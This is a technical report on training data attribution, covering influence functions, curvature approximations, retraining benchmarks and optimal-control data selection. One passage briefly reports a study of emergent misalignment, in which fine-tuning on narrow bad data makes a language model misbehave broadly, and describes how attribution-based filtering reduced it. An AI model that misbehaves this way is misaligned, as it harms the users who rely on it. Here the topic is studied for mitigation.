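Hong and colleagues then measured how much each simplification contributed to the total fall in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC. In an eight-layer network after ten passes through the data, the switch to the Gauss–Newton matrix accounted for 72% of the fall, although it caused only 3.5% of the rise in approximation error. After 1,000 passes it accounted for just 5%, while ignoring links between layers accounted for 47% and going from EK-FAC to K-FAC for 39%. A small error in the matrix can therefore make the scores much worse, depending on which simplification causes it and when training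 stops.

The experiment didn't include the identity matrix, a much cruder approximation than K-FAC. Wang and colleagues came closer to testing it in their work on inverse Hessians. They computed H⁻¹G with the usual series, so the score was a plain dot product when they used only the first term. The LDS improved slowly as they added terms.

A method called ASTRA uses EK-FAC to make the series converge faster, usually in under 200 iterations. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, with scores averaged over several trained models, the LDS was 0.25 with EK-FAC alone and 0.6 with ASTRA. EK-FAC needs extra assumptions for convolutional layers, which probably explains why the gain was so large for this network.

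Wang and colleagues also tested which part of the Hessian mattered. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, they restricted the scores to directions with curvature above a cutoff, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001. The LDS was much lower without the flat directions, which a plain dot product underweights, and it kept rising as the series converged in those directions.

Using a poor approximation of the inverse Hessian can still give worse results than leaving it out. Wang and colleagues cite published comparisons in which influence functions computed with the randomised series did worse than plain gradient dot products. They attribute the weak results to errors in computing the series, which is also sensitive to its settings.

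On a language model, the gains from curvature have so far been modest. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText and retrained it 400 times. The LDS was 0.184 for TrackStar, 0.257 for EK-FAC and 0.387 for SOURCE. TrackStar used heavily compressed gradients and EK-FAC didn't, so TrackStar's cruder curvature may not be the cause of the gap between them. Quirke and colleagues did not test the plain dot product.

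### Recovering the sentences behind a grammatical rule

Finding the text that taught a model something is a different task from predicting the results of retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues tested it in November 2026, in what they describe as the first controlled evaluation of this kind for language model pretraining. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed English text. For each of four grammatical phenomena, they used a parser to find the sentences that contained it, then trained a second model without those sentences.

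The phenomena were:

- reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself")
- quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars")
- word order in questions ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?")
- words that need a negative context, such as "anymore"

A model passed a test pair if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one. With 5.6 billion tokens, removing the reflexive sentences cut accuracy on reflexives from 75% to 50%, which is chance. Removing the sentences with words like "anymore" cut accuracy on those words from 86% to 54%. Accuracy on "there" stayed high, perhaps because the filter missed some sentences.

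The team kept only the pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, since the removed sentences presumably caused the difference. They scored each of about five million training sentences by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the phenomenon and used that as the measure of success.

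The study compared gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC. All three scores were cosines of compressed gradients from the finished model, so they differed in how they treated curvature. Gradient similarity, which replaces the curvature matrix with the identity, was consistently the weakest, and K-FAC was the best on all four grammatical phenomena. At 5.6 billion tokens, target sentences made up 86% of the best method's top ten for "there", up to 51% for question order and for words like "anymore", and only 30% for reflexives.

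BM25, the word-matching formula, scored 100% on reflexives. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the pronoun, so subtracting their scores amounts to searching for a word like "himself", and containing such a word is close to the definition of the phenomenon. BM25 tied with the best gradient method on question order and scored lower on the other two phenomena and on facts.

For facts, such as which country has Warsaw as its capital, the team removed sentences that mentioned both entities, along with many that mentioned only one. TrackStar did best and K-FAC was close, but target sentences made up at most 35% of the top ten for the model trained on the openly licensed text and 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia. The evidence for TrackStar's lead is thin because only 52 facts in one model and 261 in the other depended on the removed text, and each model had only one random seed.

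Many of the misses were still relevant. For a reflexive query, K-FAC might return a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee", which also links a pronoun to its subject. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten for facts mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These were a side effect of normalisation, because a single name makes up much of the gradient in a very short text.

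Using more accurate curvature than K-FAC's made little difference. On a smaller sample, target sentences made up an average of 56.1% of EK-FAC's top ten and 55.9% of K-FAC's, and the two methods' rankings had a correlation of at least 0.97. In the digit networks, by contrast, the difference between EK-FAC and K-FAC accounted for up to 46% of the fall in LDS.

The test may partly explain the difference. Sindlinger and colleagues also tried a version of EK-FAC that approximates the queries' gradients instead of compressing the training gradients. Its rankings correlated at only 0.20 to 0.75 with those of the other versions, but its top-ten results were at most six percentage points below the best. Two methods can therefore rank most of the training set differently and still find the target sentences about equally often.

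### Where plain gradients keep up

Sindlinger and colleagues also cite contrary evidence, reporting that Jaburi and colleagues found in *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution* (2025) that the identity and EK-FAC often matched in fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on narrow bad data. As Quirke and colleagues describe the experiment, a language model rated how misaligned each answer was, and the team traced the ratings back to the fine-tuning data. Filtering out the highest-scoring data reduced misalignment as much as, and sometimes more than, filtering with a leading classifier of harmful text.

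This is a causal test, since it changed the data and retrained the model. But a filter only has to place most of the harmful examples above a cutoff, and the order on either side of the cutoff doesn't matter. If the harmful examples have broadly similar gradients, perhaps partly because they share an answer format, almost any preconditioner might separate them from the rest.

Curvature can matter even in fine-tuning. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark that fine-tunes a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so the source of each fact is known. One task teaches made-up functions that always return the same value. Another teaches rules for sorting objects into queues. The benchmark measures recall, the share of a fact's N source documents that appear in the top N of the ranking.

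On the function task, EK-FAC's recall was 0.70 with one document per fact and 0.45 with 50. Plain dot products, cosines and TrackStar all stayed below 0.35. On the sorting task, no gradient method exceeded 0.32. BM25 did well on both tasks because the facts contain distinctive words.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss. They replaced the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token, with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). The two gradients point the same way but differ in length:

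gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

The usual loss therefore multiplies a token's gradient by 0.02 when p is 0.98 and by 0.5 when p is 0.5. Once a model has learned a fact, it confidently predicts the words that state it, so those words contribute almost nothing to the document's gradient and less predictable words dominate. RelatIF addresses the same problem among whole examples.

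In a version of the function task with 50 documents per fact and distractors that copied the query's wording, the plain dot product had a recall of 0.01. Averaging only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised recall to 0.30, changing the loss instead raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. EK-FAC was also nearly perfect with both changes, so curvature wasn't needed on this task once the loss and tokens were changed. But the model still trained on the usual loss, so the new score no longer estimates how much a training step lowers that loss.

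Correcting for curvature helped again on FTRACE-TREX, an existing fact-tracing benchmark. Yu and colleagues removed the documents each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and measured how much its factual accuracy fell. A larger fall means the method chose more influential documents. They also tested TRAK, which corrects randomly compressed gradients for curvature. With the usual loss, accuracy fell by 7% for the plain dot product, 8% for TRAK and 30% for EK-FAC. TRAK can't use the top-token rule, but with the new loss alone, accuracy fell by 40% for TRAK. With both the new loss and the rule, it fell by 23% for the dot product and 46% for EK-FAC.

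## How much do unfinished training and random seeds matter?

Influence functions assume that training has converged and that the loss has only one minimum. Most neural networks break both assumptions, since engineers usually stop training before it converges and a different random seed produces a different model. Sindlinger and colleagues list both problems among the theoretical reasons to doubt influence scores for language models.

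### What an unfinished run does to the comparison

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and 100 training examples, each with a loss of half the squared distance between θ and a target. The targets average 2, so training would end at θ = 2, but we stop at 1.5. We then delete an example with a target of 3 and continue training until θ stops moving. θ rises by 0.49, from 1.5 to about 1.99, although deleting a high target should lower it. Finishing the training raised θ by 0.5, and the deletion lowered it by only 0.01. Most other deletions would also raise θ by about 0.5, so the change mainly reflects the extra training.

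The influence formula makes a different error. At θ = 1.5, the deleted example's gradient is −1.5 and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that the deletion will move θ by −0.015. At θ = 2, the gradient would be −1 and the prediction −0.01, which is almost exactly right. Using the unfinished model overstates the effect by about 50% because the example's gradient would have shrunk with further training.

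### The early failures

Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 came from a network with only 2,616 parameters. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested whether the result held for other networks. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, and networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained each network for 60,000 steps on the full dataset, removed one example, and continued training for another 7,500 steps.

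The rank correlation between the estimated and measured effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it. Without the penalty, the Hessian also had no inverse until the team added damping, and the formula's parameter changes were much further from the measured ones. The drop in correlation probably didn't come from unfinished training, since the networks had converged, or from the order of the data, since every step used all of it.

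The correlation was also lower for larger networks. It fell from 0.82 to 0.56 when the network was widened from 8 units to 50, and it was considerably lower for a network with eight layers than for shallow ones. Basu and colleagues partly attribute the effect of depth to the deeper networks' greater curvature. On ImageNet, they found that even the measured effects of leaving out an example were noisy.

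Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They point out that the original paper reported no statistical tests. Their result suggests that some of the original differences came from chance variation between runs, though it doesn't prove that network size is irrelevant. It also isn't an exact replication, because they computed influence from the last layer alone.

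They also criticise how researchers check the estimates. The rank correlation was about 0.85 in two of their experiments, but the estimates followed the measured changes closely in one and deviated widely in the other. Continuing from the trained parameters may not be a good substitute for full retraining either. When they continued training this way on MNIST, the test loss jumped sharply, which suggests the network had left the minimum the formula describes.

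The estimates still failed on larger networks. Of the networks Epifano and colleagues trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, only a small fully connected one had a significant correlation. One possible reason is that a single example matters less in a larger dataset. Deleting one Iris flower changes the weights by 1/150, while deleting one MNIST digit changes them by 1/60,000, which is easily lost in the noise of retraining.

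### Splitting the mismatch into five parts

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) investigated why influence estimates differ from the results of retraining. They started with retraining from scratch and changed the procedure one step at a time until it matched what the influence formula computes. After each change, they measured how far the network's outputs on the training data had moved. They did this for 20 randomly chosen deletions per network.

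The table gives the average distances for three networks. The outputs have different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Source of mismatch | Change to the procedure | Small network, FashionMNIST | ResNet-20, MNIST | Two-layer language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Start from the trained parameters, not the original ones | 2.97 | 4.43 | 57.9 |
| Proximity gap | Add damping's penalty on moving away from them | 0.39 | 4.06 | 30.8 |
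| Non-convergence gap | Train towards the model's current predictions, not the true targets | 0.41 | 4.94 | 61.7 |
| Linearisation error | Replace the network and its loss with Taylor approximations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.0 |
| Solver error | Approximate the inverse Hessian | 0.01 | 0.00 | 3.3 |

For logistic regression, all five gaps were zero to three decimal places. For the neural networks, the first three were much larger than the last two. The non-convergence gap was the largest for the language model, which the team stopped training after ten passes through the data because it began to overfit. Training a network for longer reduced this gap, and stronger weight decay reduced all five. Unlike Basu and colleagues, the team found no strong relationship with depth.

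The warm-start gap exists because a network can have many minima, and the one it reaches depends on where it starts. The gap was large even though the runs from scratch used the original starting parameters and kept the original batch order for the length of the original run. So fixing the seed is not enough to make the retrained model end up near the original one.

More damping makes the inverse easier to compute and keeps the parameters where the Taylor approximation is accurate, so the last two errors shrink. But it also penalizes changes to the parameters more strongly, which widens the proximity gap.

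### The question that influence functions answer well

After the first three changes, the procedure no longer measures the effect of full retraining. It finds the parameters that minimise

(1/N) Σ D_i(θ) − (1/N) ℓ_n(θ) + (λ/2)|θ − θ_s|²

Here θ_s is the saved model, and D_i measures how far the prediction on training example i has moved from the saved model's prediction. For squared error, D_i is half the squared difference between the two predictions. The second term removes example n, and the third is the damping penalty. Bae and colleagues call the result the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). "Proximal" refers to the penalty, and "Bregman" refers to the Bregman divergence, the type of distance they use for D_i. The PBRF describes how the model would change if we removed an example while keeping the model's other predictions as they are.

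The saved model already minimises this objective before the deletion, no matter how early training stopped. In the model with 100 targets, we replace every target with the current prediction of 1.5, then subtract the loss of the deleted example at its original target of 3. Without damping, θ moves by −0.0152. The influence formula's −0.015 is close to this change, but it is a poor estimate of the −0.0101 that full training would give.

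The same thing happened in five networks trained on MNIST. The rank correlation of influence estimates with the effect of retraining from scratch was between −0.08 and 0.12, while their correlation with the PBRF was between 0.52 and 0.99.

To separate the example's effect from that of the extra training, Bae and colleagues also continued training twice from the saved model, once with the example and once without it, and measured the difference between the results. On four tasks, this raised the ordinary correlation with influence estimates from 0.05–0.44 to 0.52–0.92. Much of the disagreement with ordinary continued training therefore came from the model's unfinished training, which has little to do with the deleted example.

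"If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?" concludes that influence functions are not necessarily fragile, but accurately estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) rather than the effect of full retraining. This is fair, though the PBRF was designed to match influence functions, since its objective copies the formula's assumptions. The high correlations between the two still show that the linear approximation works on real networks, which the algebra doesn't guarantee, but they are little help to someone who needs to know what full retraining would do.

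The PBRF can be enough for other purposes, such as finding wrong labels. In a small version of MNIST with 10% of the labels replaced at random, the 20% of images with the highest PBRF self-influence included over 80% of the errors. Like TracIn's test on wrong labels, this test used only self-influence.

### How long a prediction lasts

If continuing from the saved model is the right test, the result depends on how long we continue. Schioppa and colleagues compare two runs that start together, one of which gives an example extra weight ε. They prove that the distance between the two sets of parameters is at most

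CεS(1 + e^(2AS))

S is the sum of the learning rates so far. C bounds how much the extra weight can change the gradient, and A bounds how fast the loss and its gradient can change as the parameters move.

The exponential makes this limit pessimistic, but the measured distances also grew exponentially. The team continued training a partly trained model with extra weight on 16 training examples. The distance grew quickly at first and then more slowly. For BERT, the later growth rates were between 30 and 130 per unit of S. At the learning rate of 0.00001 listed for BERT, the distance would multiply by about 1.35 to 3.7 every 1,000 steps. Both runs used the same batches and random settings, so different seeds did not cause this growth.

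A first-order prediction works only if the distance between the two models is proportional to ε. This holds for a run of any fixed length when ε is small enough. But deleting an example sets ε to −1/N, and over a long enough run even a change of that size can move the two models into regions where the loss has different slopes.

To see when predictions fail, the team computed influence scores at one checkpoint, reduced the weight of each of 32 training examples in turn, and tracked the loss on 16 test examples. For BERT, the scores predicted the changes in loss well for a few steps, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. For the image classifier, the correlation for TracIn's score peaked at about 0.3 and faded more slowly. Using three checkpoints instead of one didn't improve TracIn's predictions for BERT.

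This test may exaggerate how fast influence fades. Each run subtracted a hundredth of the example's loss at every step, while deleting one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images lowers that image's average weight in the loss by only 1/50,000. The scores were also computed at the start of the new run and didn't account for later training. MAGIC, which differentiates through every step, made accurate predictions over much longer stretches of training.

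Influence predictions that hold only briefly can still help correct a model. For each wrong prediction a model made, Schioppa and colleagues found the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed their labels to the test example's correct label, and trained for at most 50 more steps. With BERT, this fixed far more errors than relabelling random examples that had the wrongly predicted label. With the image classifier, it raised the success rate by only 2% on average.

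### When only the finished model is available

Someone who downloads a model often has no checkpoints and can't repeat its training. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose further training as the standard for this case. They continue from the finished model with and without example n, and take the difference:

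score of n = average over seeds of (L after further training without n − L after further training on everything)

The subtraction removes the effect of unfinished training, and the average reduces the effect of batch order.

Both the dot product and the influence function are approximations to this score. Let r be the gradient of the average training loss at the finished model, and Δ the change in parameters during further training. If the change is small, we can find it approximately by minimising

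r·Δ + ½ Δ·HΔ + (λ/2)|Δ|²

The last term keeps the change small. If we leave out the Hessian, training on everything gives Δ = −r/λ. Deleting n changes the gradient to r − g_n/N, so the two models differ by g_n/(λN). To first order, the score is

G·g_n / (λN)

The gradient r has cancelled out, so this is just the dot product times a constant, whether or not the model has converged.

If we keep the Hessian and treat the deletion as a small change of weight, the score becomes

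(1/N) G·(H + λI)⁻¹(g_n + H_nΔ)

This is the damped influence function with an extra term, H_nΔ, where H_n is the Hessian of example n's own loss and Δ is the change from further training on everything. The term estimates how the example's gradient will change as training continues, and is zero at convergence. In the model with 100 targets, Δ is 0.5 and H_n is 1, so the term changes the gradient from −1.5 to −1. This corrects the predicted movement from −0.015 to −0.01.

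Existing influence methods leave this term out, as did Koh and Liang when they justified using an unconverged network. Wei and colleagues also leave it out of their experiments because they want to test the methods as people use them.

They compared the methods on four tabular datasets, on CIFAR-10, and on SST-2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment. They scored 50 or 100 training examples per dataset and averaged the results of further training over 100 seeds. They measured agreement by the cosine between each method's list of scores and the list from further training.

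On most datasets, the dot product started with one of the highest similarities of any method, then lost accuracy with further training. On CIFAR-10, it did not start with one of the highest similarities. The approximation becomes less accurate when the parameters move a long way, so the decline may be faster for models that stopped further from convergence. Dividing by the lengths of both gradients generally reduced the agreement, as the derivation suggests, since it contains no such division.

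Influence functions computed with iterative methods were steadier, and their similarity sometimes rose with more training, but they never matched the dot product's best values within the training lengths tested. This partly fits the earlier geometric series, in which the dot product describes a short run and the inverse Hessian a long one. The theory doesn't explain why the influence functions remained relatively inaccurate on longer runs, but errors in the Hessian and the missing H_nΔ term are possible causes.

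Some methods that include curvature did no better. DataInf, which approximates the inverse Hessian using only gradient dot products, gave almost the same scores as the plain dot product, with a cosine similarity typically above 0.95. TRAK with a single trained model approximated further training poorly on every dataset. All the methods did much worse on CIFAR-10 and SST-2 than on the tabular data.

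Averaging over more seeds improved the agreement in every case, most noticeably for the dot product and similar methods. Part of the apparent error on any single run is therefore measurement noise.

Further training can't measure everything an example contributed. Even if only one example taught the model a fact, it can score zero once the model fits that example perfectly, as with influence functions. Wei and colleagues accept this limit and describe their score as the finished model's sensitivity to an example rather than the example's contribution to training.

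### Training as a draw from many possible models

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* builds the randomness of training into the definition of influence. The training data determine a distribution of possible models, and each run draws one model from it. An example's influence is the change in this distribution when we remove the example. We can measure the change in the average output, its variance, or the whole distribution. To compare whole distributions, the paper uses the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

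Different examples can rank highest under these measures. In a small regression task, removing one point shifted the average prediction most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs, and this point had the largest Wasserstein influence. On MNIST, the team used influence functions to choose examples whose removal should make an output vary less, and the output did vary less after retraining without them. The LDS would not detect these effects because it tests only predictions of the average.

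To estimate the new distribution without retraining, they train several models on all the data and shift each one by its own estimated response to the deletion. For a network that predicts concrete strength, the shifted models were closer to the retrained models than the original models were, both on average and in Wasserstein distance.

On this view, a low correlation with leave-one-out retraining can come from noise between runs rather than errors in the scores. This may explain some of the near-zero correlations that Bae and colleagues found, although they limited the randomness by reusing the starting parameters and batch order.

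### Influence functions without a unique minimum

The same paper also derives influence functions without assuming a single minimum. It follows the unrolled derivative, which is the rate at which the parameters respond to an example's weight, through a run of SGD with random batches. The theorem needs six conditions:

- The Hessian and the example's gradient are bounded and don't change abruptly.
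- The learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum, as with rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.
- The parameters and the derivative stay bounded during training.
- At every local minimum, the example's gradient has no component in the directions where the Hessian is zero.
- The nonzero eigenvalues at these minima stay above some fixed positive number.
- Gradient flow that starts near the minima converges to them quickly enough.

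If the run approaches local minima, the derivative approaches the influence function at those minima, plus a possible component in the flat directions. The influence function here uses a pseudoinverse of the Hessian, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and ignores the rest. If the run ends at a saddle, the authors expect the derivative to grow without limit.

A loss of ½(a + b − 1)² shows how this works with many minima. Every point on the line a + b = 1 is a minimum, and the seed decides where on the line training stops. Adding an example with a loss of ½(a + b − 2)² at a small weight raises a and b by 0.5 each per unit of weight, wherever training stopped, so the shift is the same for every seed.

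An example whose loss depends on *a* alone would break the fourth condition. Nothing holds the model in place along the line, so even a tiny weight on the example could eventually move it a long way. The derivative would keep growing as training continued.

The theorem doesn't require a unique minimum, but it still requires convergence. It describes a limit that no finite run reaches, and a constant learning rate doesn't satisfy the second condition. In the concrete experiment, the predictions from unrolling and from influence functions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and agreed better at lower learning rates. The component in the flat directions had little effect on the outputs, because the output gradients lay almost entirely in the curved directions.

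A second theorem replaces SGD with a Boltzmann distribution, in which models with lower loss are exponentially more likely. As the distribution concentrates on the global minima, influence functions give the best small shift from the models trained with an example to those trained without it. This result requires the example to have the same loss at every global minimum. A network that can fit all its training data perfectly meets that condition, but then all its influence scores are zero.

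## Should all training examples contribute equally?

An engineer can also use gradient scores to decide what a model should train on next. The desired loss falls at a rate equal to the weighted average of the contributions, so at any moment it falls fastest when all the weight is on the example with the largest G·g_n. That example's contribution usually shrinks as the model fits it, until it equals another example's and the weight has to be split between the two. Later, a third example may also need some of the weight.

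### The Learning Law

Gu and colleagues arrive at equal contributions from a different starting point. They allow every example's weight γ_n(t) to change throughout a training run of length T, and look for the weights that minimise the area under the curve of the desired loss:

minimise ∫ L dt from 0 to T, with Σ γ_n = 1 and every γ_n ≥ 0

A small area means that the loss falls early and stays low. The area also measures how well the model compresses text as it trains. If a model gives a token probability q, a good code can store the token in about −log₂ q bits, which is the token's loss in bits. Adding up the losses during training therefore gives the length of a text compressed by a model that is still learning. The argument is exact for training text that the model sees once. Gu and colleagues extend it to the desired loss, and admit that this step is not entirely rigorous.

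Their Learning Law says that under the best weights, any two examples m and n that have non-zero weight at time t satisfy

G·g_m = G·g_n = −dL/dt

If the desired loss is falling at a rate of 10, every example in use contributes 10. An example with a zero or negative contribution should get no weight until the model has converged.

### How the proof works

The proof replaces each weight with its running total, Γ_n(t), which is the integral of γ_n from the start of training to time t. It treats L as a function of these totals and adds the constraints with multipliers ν(t) and μ_n(t):

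F = L + ν (Σ dΓ_n/dt − 1) + Σ μ_n dΓ_n/dt

The multiplier μ_n is never negative, and it is zero whenever example n has non-zero weight. A path that minimises an integral must satisfy the Euler–Lagrange equation, which here becomes

dν/dt + dμ_n/dt = ∂L/∂Γ_n

For an example in use, μ_n is at its lowest possible value, so its rate of change is zero. Therefore ∂L/∂Γ_n = dν/dt, which is the same for every example in use.

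Adding a little total weight to example n moves the parameters along −g_n, so Gu and colleagues set ∂L/∂Γ_n = −G·g_n. The contributions of all examples in use are therefore equal. Their weighted average is the speed at which the desired loss falls, so each contribution equals that speed.

### Experiments on two small models

Gu and colleagues find near-optimal weights by treating a whole training run as one very deep network, with a layer for each training step. They use backpropagation to compute how the area under the loss curve depends on each example's weight at each step. Starting from equal weights, they repeatedly adjust the weights slightly and rerun the training until the area almost stops shrinking.

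They did this for a perceptron (a single-layer classifier) with 128 inputs and 4,096 training examples. The desired examples came from a shifted distribution. They also did it for a two-layer Transformer with 1.7 million parameters. They trained it for 4,000 steps on 16,384 short texts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They corrupted half of these texts with 20 random edits each, such as replacing or repeating a word fragment, and left the desired texts clean.

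On test examples that the search had not used, the perceptron reached the ordinary run's final loss 5.50 times as fast, and the Transformer reached it 2.41 times as fast. These speedups exclude the computation used by the search, which went through the Transformer's whole run 15 times. The search also adjusted about 66 million weights, one for each text at each step, so the result is best read as an estimate of how much faster training could be with nearly ideal data weighting.

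Gu and colleagues then fitted the Transformer's loss after t steps with a scaling law, L₀ + (B/t)^β. The optimised weights lowered B by 93.7% and raised β by 18.7%, from 0.12 to 0.14. If both changes held for 10 million steps, the speedup would exceed 9 times, but that is 2,500 times as long as the run they measured. In runs of 1,000 to 8,000 steps, with more data in the longer ones, the speedup rose only from 2.16 to 2.48 times.

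To test the law, they divided the weighted mean contribution at each step by the standard deviation among examples with non-zero weight. A higher ratio means the contributions are closer to equal. This ratio generally rose as the search found better weights, and a fitted curve went to infinity at a compression ratio slightly beyond the best one they reached.

The rise is good evidence that better weights go with more similar contributions. The evidence for exact equality is weaker, because the formula they chose for the curve always goes to infinity somewhere. Dropping unhelpful examples would also raise the ratio without making the others more alike. For three equally weighted examples with contributions of 12, 8 and −10, the ratio is about 0.3. Removing the last example raises it to 3.5, although the other two contributions are unchanged.

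As the search approached the optimal weights, the share of examples with zero or negative contributions that got exactly zero weight approached 100%. Examples that the model had already learned also lost weight. Among perceptron examples with a loss below one millionth, over 90% had less than a fifth of the largest weight. Their gradients are nearly zero, so they can't contribute as much as the others while the desired loss is still falling.

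Redundant examples also lost weight. The perceptron has far fewer inputs than training examples, so many examples are combinations of others. The law implies that at least one of these examples gets no weight. Gu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the Transformer, even though it has more parameters than training texts.

### Two problems with the law

Equal contributions don't guarantee good training. If one example has all the weight throughout the run, there is no second example to compare it with, so the condition holds automatically. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is necessary but not sufficient, and suggest that a practical method may need extra terms to rule out such solutions.

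The other problem is that the proof treats the desired loss as a function of each example's accumulated weight, but the parameters also depend on when the examples received that weight. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0, and we train it on two examples with targets of 1 and −1. Each example's loss is half the squared difference between θ and its target. If we train on the first example and then the second, for one unit of time each, θ ends at −0.40. In the opposite order, it ends at +0.40. The accumulated weights are the same in both cases, so θ can't be a function of them alone.

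The partial derivative has the same issue. Giving an example more weight at the current step changes every later gradient, but G·g_n measures only the immediate effect on the desired loss.

### What the best weights really equalise

The standard tool for problems like this is Pontryagin's maximum principle, which *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) presents as a necessary condition for optimal control. Gu and colleagues mention the principle but find its solution hard to interpret for language models, so they derive a condition they consider looser. The comparison and example below are this report's own work rather than published results.

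Let p(t) be the gradient, with respect to the current parameters, of the area that is still to come. It satisfies

dp/dt = −G + Σ γ_k H_k p, with p(T) = 0

where H_k is the Hessian of example k's loss. The maximum principle says that the best weights go only to examples with the largest value of p·g_n. Examples in use must therefore have equal p·g_n, which measures how much a small step on example n would reduce the rest of the area.

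To see when the two conditions agree, differentiate p·g_n along the training path:

d(p·g_n)/dt = −G·g_n + Σ γ_k p·(H_k g_n − H_n g_k)

If two examples both stay in use over an interval, their values of p·g_n are equal throughout it and change at the same rate. If H_k g_n = H_n g_k also holds for every pair of examples, the sum disappears and the two examples have equal values of G·g_n, as the Learning Law requires.

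This extra condition means that the order of steps doesn't matter. If we take a step of size ε on example k and then one on n, the result differs from the opposite order by about ε²(H_k g_n − H_n g_k). When the expression in parentheses is zero everywhere, the parameters depend only on the accumulated weights, and the original proof works. Examples that affect separate parameters meet the condition, but the examples with targets of 1 and −1 don't, because the expression has magnitude 2 for them.

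The exact condition also depends on how much training is left. Just before the end, p is approximately (T − t)G, so comparing p·g_n across examples is the same as comparing the dot products G·g_n. If a lot of training remains and G and the Hessian H of the weighted loss hardly change, p approaches H⁻¹G, and the examples in use have equal influence functions, G·H⁻¹g_n. The unrolled score changes from dot product to influence function in the same way as the number of steps grows.

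### A mixture that breaks the law

The long valley from earlier, with a curvature of 10 along parameter a and 0.1 along b, shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose two training examples have these curvatures. Example A has its lowest loss at (1, 0) and example B at (0, 1). The desired loss is half the squared distance from (1, 1), a point that minimizing either example's loss alone does not reach.

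With a fixed share u of the weight on A, training settles at (u, 1 − u). The desired loss is lowest when the weights are equal, where it is 0.25. At that point G = (−0.5, −0.5), and the gradients are (−5, 0.05) for A and (5, −0.05) for B. The dot products are 2.475 for A and −2.475 for B, so this mixture violates the Learning Law. Both influence functions are zero, as the exact condition requires.

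Another policy starts from the equal mixture and always favours the example with the larger dot product, sharing the weight when they tie. At first, A gets all the weight. Parameter a moves quickly towards 1, and the desired loss drops to about 0.13 by time 0.3. Parameter b then drifts slowly towards 0, undoing the gain. Training eventually settles with 99% of the weight on A, equal contributions from both examples, and a desired loss of 0.49. This policy satisfies the Learning Law, but its final loss is almost twice that of a policy that breaks it.

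In a long run, varying the weights can't do much better than keeping them equal. The average position must lie close to one that a fixed mixture could reach, and because the desired loss is convex, its average over the run can't be lower than its value at the average position. The best policy therefore spends most of a long run near the equal mixture, so the Learning Law isn't even a necessary condition in general.

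*The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls policies "myopic selection" when they gain immediate usefulness but harm later learning, retention or robustness. It proposes adding terms that reward broad coverage and discourage concentration on a narrow kind of data. In the valley, a limit on concentration would help by keeping more weight on B.

### Scoring data by its later effects

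*Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the successor to the Learning Law, uses the maximum principle directly. It presents PDS, a method that chooses a training set before the main run begins. Each example has one fixed weight for the whole run, so its score must sum the example's effects over all the steps.

PDS first runs training forwards and saves the parameters. It then works backwards to compute a "target vector", p_t, which is the discrete version of p:

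p_T = G_T

p_t = G_t + (I − ηH_t) p_{t+1}

The score of example n is

Σ p_{t+1}·g_n, summing over the steps t = 0 to T − 1

with g_n taken at step t. The factors (I − ηH_t) are the ones from unrolling, but PDS adds up the effects on the desired loss at every later step, not just the last. Multiplied by the learning rate, the score is how fast the total area falls as example n gains weight.

Taken literally, the condition puts all the weight on the highest-scoring example unless several examples tie. Gu and colleagues reply that many examples can tie once the weights are optimal, and that putting all the weight on one example can meet the condition without being the best choice. Their algorithm therefore raises each example's weight in proportion to its score. For large datasets, they start from equal weights and stop after one round, so the experiments show how well the score ranks data but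 don't test whether the final weights are optimal.

"Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models" scored texts by their effect on a model's loss on LIMA, a set of 1,030 high-quality instructions and responses. To limit computation, it scored only 160,000 texts, using a model with 160 million parameters. The scoring started from five checkpoints, saved between steps 10,000 and 50,000 of ordinary training, and followed the effects for 100 steps from each. Another small model was then trained to predict the scores from the text, and used to select 50 billion tokens from a web collection of 125 billion.

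New models trained on the selected text did better than models trained on the same amount of randomly chosen text. Average accuracy on nine tasks rose from 43.2% to 45.0% for a 160-million-parameter model, from 47.0% to 48.2% at 470 million, and from 49.3% to 51.0% at one billion. A 1.7-billion-parameter model needed about half the training compute to match the accuracy of one trained on randomly chosen text. Selecting the data took about a ninth of the compute needed to train a model of that size, and the data can be reused to train later models.

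PDS also helped when data was scarce. With only 50 billion tokens available, training four times on the best quarter gave the lowest test loss of the options tested. Ordinary training would have needed an estimated 1.8 times as much data to match it.

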